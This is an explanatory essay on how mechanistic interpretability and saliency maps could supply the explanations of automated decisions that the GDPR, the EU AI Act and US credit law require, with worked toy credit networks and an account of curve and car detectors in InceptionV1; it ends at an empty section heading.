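# Reverse Engineering Neural Networks to Explain and Account for Their Decisions

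## Circuits, and what the law asks of an explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. A network's designers choose its architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces this work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept's representation over many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what the parts of an image classifier had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. A research programme called Circuits laid the foundations of the present field in 2020, and researchers soon extended its methods from image classifiers to language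 models.

Much of this work is motivated by safety, as researchers hope to detect and control dangerous behaviour that external tests would miss. Reverse engineering might also serve accountability, where a rejected loan applicant, a judge hearing the complaint or an accident investigator wants to know why a system produced a particular result. Whether it can tell them depends on what it recovers from the network and what the law entitles them to.

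### Weights, activations and logits

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. It starts from a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries on a credit application. Each unit of a layer, a neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function f:

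a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

Suppose a neuron in a credit-scoring network has two inputs, unpaid bills and years at the current address, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a bias of zero. For an applicant with two unpaid bills and four years at one address, the sum is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the neuron is active, and later layers may count that against the applicant. Six years at the same address would bring the sum to zero.

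A network's weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them over many examples to reduce the network's error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from one input to the next. An account of a single decision therefore needs both the weights, which are the same for every applicant, and the activations that this applicant's data produced.

The last layer gives each possible output a score. In a language model these scores are called logits, and there is one for every possible next piece of text. A standard formula turns them into probabilities. The probability of option i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all options j, where zᵢ is the logit of option i. For two options with logits 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%.

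### What a transformer adds

Today's large language models are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

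Two kinds of component do this. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each position i it computes weights αᵢⱼ over position i and the positions before it, according to how well a "query" vector at i matches a "key" vector at j, and then adds up the "value" vectors vⱼ in those proportions:

output at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

In the sentence "Mary lost the keys, so she", a head could carry information about "Mary" to the position of "she" this way. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token position separately and consists of neurons like the invented one above. A transformer layer contains several attention heads and usually one MLP. After the final layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position and converts it into logits.

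Every component adds to the same stream, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of the heads and MLPs. An analyst can therefore measure how much each component raised or lowered a given logit. The shared stream also makes the wiring dense, because a head in an early layer can influence one many layers later without any direct weight between them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 connections among these components, the input and the output.

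### Reverse engineering

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of instructions that a machine can run but a person can barely read. In software, reverse engineering means reconstructing the source code from the binary. Olah, one of the founders of the Circuits programme, compared a trained network to such a binary in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program's state at a given moment, and the features inside the network to its variables. Nothing corresponds to the source code, because training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights. Mechanistic interpretability aims to supply something like that missing source code.

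Olah guessed that reverse engineering any interesting network would be harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. That would make the task extremely hard but not impossible, and Olah suggested starting with small portions of a network and expanding them. The analogy is a little optimistic because a trained network, unlike a binary, does not come from code that people wrote and could read, and there is no guarantee that a short, readable version of it exists.

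Researchers describe what they recover in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, either by a neuron or by a direction in activation space (a fixed combination of many neurons). For example, a neuron that responds to wheels in photographs represents the feature "wheel". Olah was inclined to define a feature as a fundamental unit of the network's computation but could not make that idea precise, and admitted to having no fully satisfactory definition. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In one image classifier circuit, a car detector receives positive weights from a window detector at the top of its field of view and a wheel detector at the bottom. Researchers who identify a circuit are therefore making a claim about steps inside the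 network, whereas a saliency map only scores parts of the input by how much they influenced the output.

Looking at weights and activations gives an analyst a hypothesis about a circuit. To test it, the analyst has to interfere with the network and compare what happens with what the hypothesis predicts. There are three common ways of doing so:

- Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes: an analyst sets the wheel detector's activation to zero and checks whether the car detector still responds to cars.
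- Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another: an analyst takes an activation from a run on "The capital of Italy is", inserts it into a run on "The capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.
- Steering means adding or subtracting a feature during a run to change the model's behaviour: an analyst adds a feature for the French language while the model answers an English question, and checks whether the answer comes out in French.

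The degree to which an explanation survives such tests, and so matches what the model computed, is its faithfulness.

A recurring obstacle in this work is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Sharing causes little interference when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together. Olah described toy models in which training packed five features into two dimensions once the features were sparse enough. Transformers appear to use superposition much more than image classifiers do. This is a problem for accountability because an analyst who names a neuron after its most visible role may miss another role, which may have determined the decision under review.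 Olah had the same worry about safety, because without an understanding of superposition, unknown behaviour could always appear suddenly.

### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), arose from a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a customer, referred to as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in such assessments, which rated CK's creditworthiness as insufficient.

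CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose how the assessment worked. The company challenged the order in court. It had already told her, among other things, that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in October 2019. The company still supplied nothing further, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

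The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell CK. The expert said it had to disclose, at a minimum, four things: the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also give CK a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The court had reason to want such a check, because the information the company had already given CK showed that she had very good credit, while the profiling that led to the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

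Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governed the case. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for decisions that national or EU law authorises, and for explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, state a point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules cover credit scores because the same Court had already read Article 22 broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023) and treated automated credit scoring as an automated decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

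On 27 February 2025 the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) contains a genuine right to an explanation. The company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach her result. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions effectively, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons. It therefore refused to accept "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must provide an explanation even when the process is complex. If the actual profiling differed from the result CK had seen, the company also had to explain the difference.

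The Court asks for an explanation of the procedure the system actually followed, which circuit analysis is meant to recover. But a circuit diagram on its own looks very much like the detailed description of steps that the Court rejected, so someone would have to translate it into plain language.

The Court also suggested that, in a case of profiling like this one, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. Anyone who can rerun the scoring system with altered inputs can find this out without looking inside it. For the invented neuron above, the explanation would be that the neuron would have stayed inactive if the applicant had lived at the address for six years instead of four. That is useful to the applicant, but the same explanation could be true of many different networks. It does not show whether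 the network used length of residence as a sign of stability or as a stand-in for recent immigration, which might decide a complaint of discrimination.

The Court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national rule that denies people access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did, is incompatible with the GDPR. An explanation may therefore have two readers with very different training, the person concerned and an expert working for a judge. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services companies about the ruling on credit scoring.

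### Other duties to explain, and their dates

Besides the GDPR, the EU has the AI Act of 2024, which gives individuals a right to explanation and requires providers of "high-risk" systems to keep technical documentation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, have long required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

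| Text | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | The logic involved, meaning the procedure and principles actually applied | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision that rests on the output of a listed high-risk system | The role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
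| AI Act Annex IV | Authorities that examine the provider's technical documentation | The general logic of the system, and the means of interpreting its outputs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | An applicant whom a lender refuses | The specific, principal reasons for the refusal | The 1970s |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems shortly before the original deadline because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and the assessment of creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The same dates apply to the duty to file the documentation in Annex IV. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act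 Implementation Timeline* (2026) adds that companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million may now use a simplified template for this documentation.

The postponement did not change Article 86, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But its right covers only decisions made with high-risk systems from Annex III, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk do not apply before December 2027. On the most natural reading, people can make little use of the right until then. Systems already on the market by that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

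*Article 86*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations". This right covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a case like CK's would still fall under the GDPR. In the amended text of Annex IV that Mahale quotes, point 2(b) requires the provider to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Both points concern the system in general and do not oblige anyone to account for a single decision.

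American law is older and more concrete. Under Regulation B, a lender must give an applicant the principal reasons for an adverse decision or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It is not enough to say that the score was too low or that the application failed the lender's internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. It also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

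### Five requirements

These texts differ in wording and in whom they protect. Together with recent writing on how interpretability could support audits and decisions, they yield five requirements for an explanation.

1. It must match the computation. The Court's phrase "actually applied" asks for this, and so does the American rule that reasons must come from factors really scored. CK received a description that pointed to very good credit when the assessment in use pointed the other way. For a circuit the corresponding test is faithfulness, which an analyst can establish only by intervening on the network.

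2. It must concern this decision. A correct account of how a scoring system works in general could satisfy point 2(b) of Annex IV and still leave CK ignorant of what lowered her own score.

3. It must leave out nothing decisive. This is a weaker demand than completeness, since the Court turned down a catalogue of every step and Article 86 asks only for the "main elements". But it is still a hard one. An explanation can account for nine tenths of a calculation and fail because the remaining tenth tipped the result, and superposition makes it difficult to know what the remaining tenth contains.

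4. A second analyst must be able to reproduce it. No legal text here lays this down in so many words. The Vienna court came closest when it asked whether CK must be able to verify what the company told her, and the CJEU's answer stopped short of giving her the list of other people's scores that the expert had wanted. Still, a court or authority that examines secret material on someone's behalf depends on experts, and an expert's finding has little value if an equally competent colleague would arrive at a different one. Mahale, who has tested circuit analysis as regulatory evidence on this very point, puts the principle briefly: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion."

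5. The person who needs it must be able to use it. The GDPR demands plain language, and BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. What counts as usable varies with the reader. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, that a policymaker works from summaries of a whole system, and that even a developer gets little from the finding that two layers interact. CK would need a few sentences that she could dispute. To write them, someone must cut a long analysis down, and that person has to know already which parts of it were decisive.

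## Saliency maps and how they differ from circuits

For a credit application, a saliency map would score each entry in the applicant's data by its influence on the decision, and the highest-scoring entries would look a lot like the "principal reasons" that American lenders have to give. Such a map takes seconds to make, and if it were also reliable, courts and regulators would have little need for circuits.

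### Gradients

The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to see which pixels had led an image classifier to its answer. They took the score S_c that the network gives to a class c, such as "dog", and computed its gradient, meaning the rate at which the score would change if one pixel changed slightly and the rest stayed as they were. The saliency of pixel i is the size of that rate, without its sign:

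Mᵢ = |∂S_c/∂xᵢ|

The idea comes from linear models, in which each pixel has one fixed weight and the size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but it is approximately linear very close to a given image, and the gradient gives the weights there. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds all of them in one backward pass. The maps were good enough to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network without object locations, yet a localiser they built from its maps had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

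The gradient only describes the immediate surroundings of the input, though, and this causes trouble where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated the problem with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The earlier credit-scoring neuron used a function called ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient-based saliency map gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. If x were years of steady employment, the map would wrongly indicate that employment played no part in approving an applicant with two years.

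### Integrated gradients

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the distance is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. The score (or "attribution") is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the inputs' scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

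They also proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The scores still depend on assumptions, because the proof fixes the family of methods in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which limits the output. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both are on. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. A lender who had to state the principal reasons for a decision would get one reason from integrated gradients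 and two from the Shapley method.

### One network, two explanations

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how a circuit differs. Suppose a lender's network has two inputs: x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a mortgage and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is the same for a car loan. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The lender approves an application when y is 1 and refuses it when y is 0.

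| Mortgage (x₁) | Car loan (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |

An applicant with both loans is refused and wants to know why. At (1, 1) both neurons are active, and a small increase in either input raises h₁ and h₂ by the same amount, so y changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient is therefore −1 for each input, which suggests that both loans counted against the applicant. That is true of small changes, and paying off just one loan would lead to approval. But an applicant who paid off both loans because both gradients were negative would be refused again.

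For integrated gradients, the natural baseline is the applicant with no loans, (0, 0). On the first half of the path to (1, 1), only h₁ is active, and the gradient for each input is 1. On the second half, h₂ is also active, and the gradient is −1. The halves cancel, so each loan gets a score of 0. The applicant would conclude that the loans had nothing to do with the refusal, although they were the network's only inputs.

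The weights show how the network computes its output. The first neuron counts the loans, the second counts the loans beyond the first, and the output adds one point for every loan and subtracts two for every extra one. The rule is therefore "one but not both". From the weights, we can also predict that ablating h₂ will raise the output for this applicant from 0 to 2, and it does. We can't predict this from a saliency map because it only has scores for x₁ and x₂.

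An investigator who only wanted the rule could have run all four possible applicants through the network without looking inside. This stops being practical as the inputs multiply, since thirty yes-or-no entries already allow more than a billion different applicants. It also leaves open how the network arrives at its outputs. Consider a second network:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

g₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

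y = 1 − g₁ − g₂

When neither input is negative, this network has the same output as the first, so its gradients and integrated gradients at (1, 1) are also the same. But it computes that output differently, by starting from one point and subtracting the distance from exactly one loan. Ablating g₁ raises the refused applicant's output to 1, whereas ablating h₂ in the first network raised it to 2.

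Sundararajan and colleagues require every attribution method to ignore such differences, a requirement they call implementation invariance. This makes sense for deciding which inputs deserve credit. The CJEU, however, asked for the procedure "actually applied", and two procedures that always give the same output get the same saliency map, so the map can't show which one was applied. The difference is harmless here, but it would not be if one of the networks relied on a proxy for recent immigration.

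### Maps of untrained networks

A saliency map for a photograph can't be checked against correct scores because none exist, and people tend to trust a map that highlights what they would have looked at themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend at all on what a network has learned.

One test replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and made a new map after each step. It also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot when that learning is gone. The other test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. The test then compared its maps with those of a network trained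 on the true labels. The experiments covered Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. It discards negative gradients during the backward pass. With these two failing methods, the map of a bird looked the same when all the weights were random. It also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained network.

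With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the scores became random almost immediately. The outline survived because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the bird's shape is still visible even when the gradients are noise.

Several researchers have since found fault with the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, summarise earlier work which found that integrated gradients pass if the comparison of maps takes signs into account. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a good map will highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They designed tasks without this problem,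 such as classifying pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. For an espresso next to a baboon, Guided BackProp highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained and both pictures when it was untrained, so it passed.

Binder and colleagues added that maps of pure noise do very well in the test, because two samples of noise never resemble each other. They also argued that a correct map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are randomized, because later layers cannot use anything the early layers do not respond to, such as the surface of a lake. In their own experiment, they covered parts of each image and measured the effect on the output. Guided BackProp clearly beat both plain and integrated gradients. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods in this kind of test depends heavily on what replaces the covered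 pixels. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that the results for images do not carry over directly to text.

Given these objections, a failed test is a reason to suspect a method but doesn't prove it useless, and a pass means little when noise also passes. The warning against judging a saliency map by its appearance still holds. It also applies to other interpretability methods, which can produce convincing findings even in untrained networks.

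### What a score cannot predict

Even a correctly computed score may not answer the reader's question. CK might want to know whether living at her address longer would have helped, and a regulator might want to know whether a network's output depends on something it shouldn't. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods cannot in general answer either question better than guessing. These methods are complete, as defined above, and linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. They include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

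With a single input, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the curve does in between. Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1), which is the lender's formula with one input that can have any value. At x = 1.5 the output is 0.5, so the score from a baseline of 0 is +0.5. Yet the slope there is −1, so raising x would lower the output. The straight line f(x) = x/3 gives the same score at x = 1.5 but rises everywhere.

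The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour near x (rising, falling or flat) and any score, some model has both, provided the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood and the class of models is rich enough, as ordinary ReLU networks are. This is because the function can be changed elsewhere to produce the chosen score. Someone who sees only the scores therefore cannot reliably tell models in which more income helps from models in which it hurts. The worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

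To test whether the scores are more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and compared what they would infer from the scores with what happened when they varied the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. They also proved that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. This is consistent with the lender's network, where the gradient correctly predicted the effect of paying off a little of either loan.

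They advise settling on an exact question and then running the model many times. If the model has ten inputs and its output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The procedure detects over 90% of such cases and produces no false positives. It provides the kind of what-if evidence that the CJEU was willing to accept.

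*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related theorem about ranking inputs by importance. When two inputs are strongly correlated, as income and rent often are, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. A ranking that stays the same across these models must then be wrong for at least one model, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. Retraining a lender's model could therefore change an applicant's "principal reason" without changing the decision.

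### Input attribution in language models

For a language model, an attribution method scores each token of the prompt for its effect on the predicted next token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small Llama 3.2 model had to predict a person's politics. The paper's gradient method traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South", so a reader can see which associations to object to. In tests that removed tokens from the prompt, two of its three new methods beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

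But the older methods are a weak baseline. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared eight attribution methods with random numbers on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first used an existing measure, which keeps high-scoring words, deletes others, and checks how well the model's prediction survives. On film reviews, random numbers scored 0.132 and integrated gradients only 0.089, because the random numbers kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients about 18. When every method had to keep the same number of words, the attribution methods beat random numbers only if more than about half of the text remained, and no method was clearly the best. In the reverse test, which deletes the high-scoring words, integrated gradients and random numbers tied on one of the two models, averaging 0.499 each.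 It is unclear whether the methods rank the wrong words highest or the models need more context.

People affected by a decision often want to know why a system chose one outcome over another. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked this about models' mistakes. They looked for the first token where a model went wrong and a replacement that would have corrected the error, then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the prompt. They obtained clean token pairs for only about a fifth of 926 failures by Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. Even in these cases, the attributions were only sometimes informative.

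Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, so the prompt affects the answer partly through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a way to trace this indirect influence. On two question-answering datasets, the method improved faithfulness in all 40 comparisons with direct attribution, by 11% on average.

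### What a circuit adds and what it costs

Saliency maps meet two of the five requirements well. Their scores concern a single decision, and they refer to things the person knows, such as a car loan or a phrase in a letter. Someone who never had a car loan can dispute the score at once. Saliency maps also take little compute and work on any differentiable model. Their reproducibility is less certain. A second analyst with the same network, method and baseline gets the same numbers, but another reasonable baseline or method may give different ones.

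The problem is the other two requirements. A gradient is a true fact about the network, but people easily read too much into it. A saliency map also gives each input only one number, which cannot express a rule like "one but not both", so the explanation can leave out what decided the case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that a saliency map "may reveal sensitivity without explaining mechanism".

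A circuit describes the intermediate steps and the rule that combines them, and an analyst can catch a wrong explanation by testing its predictions about ablation and patching. An analyst can test a saliency map only by varying the input.

Finding a circuit takes far more work than making a saliency map. Current tools for finding circuits in language models rely on transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate the model's MLPs using a few features at a time. Tan and colleagues note that each model needs its own transcoders, that the analysis requires heavy computation and considerable human expertise, and that it usually works only on short prompts. Their longest tasks averaged 12,374 tokens, while a common toolkit for such work has a default limit of 2,048 for the same family of models. They used a less demanding attribution method instead. Some developers try to avoid the problem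 by training models to be interpretable from the start, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

The lender's network also makes circuit analysis look easier than it is. Its weights were quick to read because it had only two neurons and its inputs had names. In a real network, an analyst must find out what each neuron responds to before interpreting the weights between them.

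## Curves, cars and cats in an image classifier

The Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill that ran from March 2020 into 2021, was the first large attempt to find out what the neurons of a real network respond to. A group at OpenAI started the series, which is mainly about InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories.

### Three claims

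Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the thread with three claims that they called deliberately speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, often to single neurons, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can understand these too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

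Many researchers doubted the first claim, which the second depends on. Some thought that networks relied mostly on texture, and that neurons that seemed to represent ears or wheels only happened to correlate with them.

The third claim, universality, affects how much work an audit takes. If the same circuits form every time a model is trained, an expert who has examined one version of a system can reuse some of that work on the next, rather than starting over with each retrained model. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three other well-known classifiers, but had not compared whole circuits across networks.

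They also argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change.

### Evidence that a neuron detects curves

Their main example was a group of neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors but disagreed about detectors for ears or faces. Curves made a good test case because they fall somewhere between the two. The neurons come in families whose members each respond to the same curve at a different angle.

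Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of which concern what the neurons respond to. First, they optimised images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualisation, and the resulting images reliably showed curves. Second, the training photographs that activated each neuron most contained curves at the expected angle. Third, they drew artificial curves of many shapes, and the neurons responded to those near the right angle but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Fourth, as they rotated photographs, one neuron's activation fell while its neighbour's rose, and together the family covered the full circle.

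These tests make up for each other's weaknesses. A photograph with a curve in it also contains other things that might be activating the neuron. Feature visualisation avoids this problem, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, but it only shows what produces the strongest response.

The other three arguments use the weights. The connections from earlier neurons form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves, later neurons that depend on the curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals, and researchers can write a working curve detector by hand. Even with all seven arguments, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that something other than a curve occasionally activates these neurons. They could only say that any such stimulus is rare or has a weaker effect.

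### From lines to curves

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A 5 × 5 grid connects an early detector to a curve detector, with one weight for each of 25 neighbouring positions. When the early detector is active at one of these positions, it raises the curve detector's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

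The inputs to the curve detectors are mainly line detectors and cruder curve detectors from earlier layers. For example, the edge of an arch climbs on the left, runs level at the top and falls on the right. An arch detector therefore has positive weights from detectors of climbing edges on the left of its grid, level edges at the top and falling edges on the right. An arch in the photograph matches all of these. A level straight line matches only the top, and a bowl shape matches neither side because its edge falls on the left and climbs on the right. The arch detector also has negative weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation, so a bowl suppresses it.

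Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from an early detector to a curve detector of the same orientation. The positive weights traced the curve, and the weights around them were zero or slightly negative. For a detector at another angle, the pattern was rotated by that angle.

Writing the weights by hand is a stronger test of the explanation than finding a pattern in the trained weights. The researchers set every weight from their description of the procedure, without copying any from the trained network, and the resulting neurons responded much like the original curve detectors. If the description had missed something essential, the handwritten version would have behaved differently. This result would give a court-appointed expert very strong evidence that the explanation matches the computation, which is the first of the five requirements.

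The match is still not perfect. The trained detectors also have many small weights whose role the researchers did not understand. Each 5 × 5 grid is the product of two sets of weights, and the network has a ReLU between them that the researchers left out to get a single readable picture. Both simplifications seem harmless for curves, but an opposing expert would probably ask about them.

### Windows above wheels

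The car detector described earlier, which combines windows above with wheels below, is a neuron further into the network, in layer mixed4c. With invented numbers, its calculation could look like this:

car = ReLU(2 × windows above + 2 × wheels below − windows below − wheels above − 3)

An upright car has windows above and wheels below, so the sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the neuron is active. A house has windows above but no wheels, so the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A car lying on its roof has wheels above and windows below, so the sum is −1 − 1 − 3 = −5 and the neuron is inactive.

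Suppose a vehicle whose camera system used this detector drove into an overturned car. A saliency map of an ordinary car would highlight the windows and wheels but would not show that their arrangement mattered. An investigator who had the circuit could predict the failure from the weights and check the prediction by turning some photographs upside down. The investigator could also explain a single decision by putting that photograph's activations into the same formula and seeing which terms were missing. In a real network this neuron is only one route to the answer "car", so the investigator would also have to check what the other routes contributed.

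### The cat and car neuron

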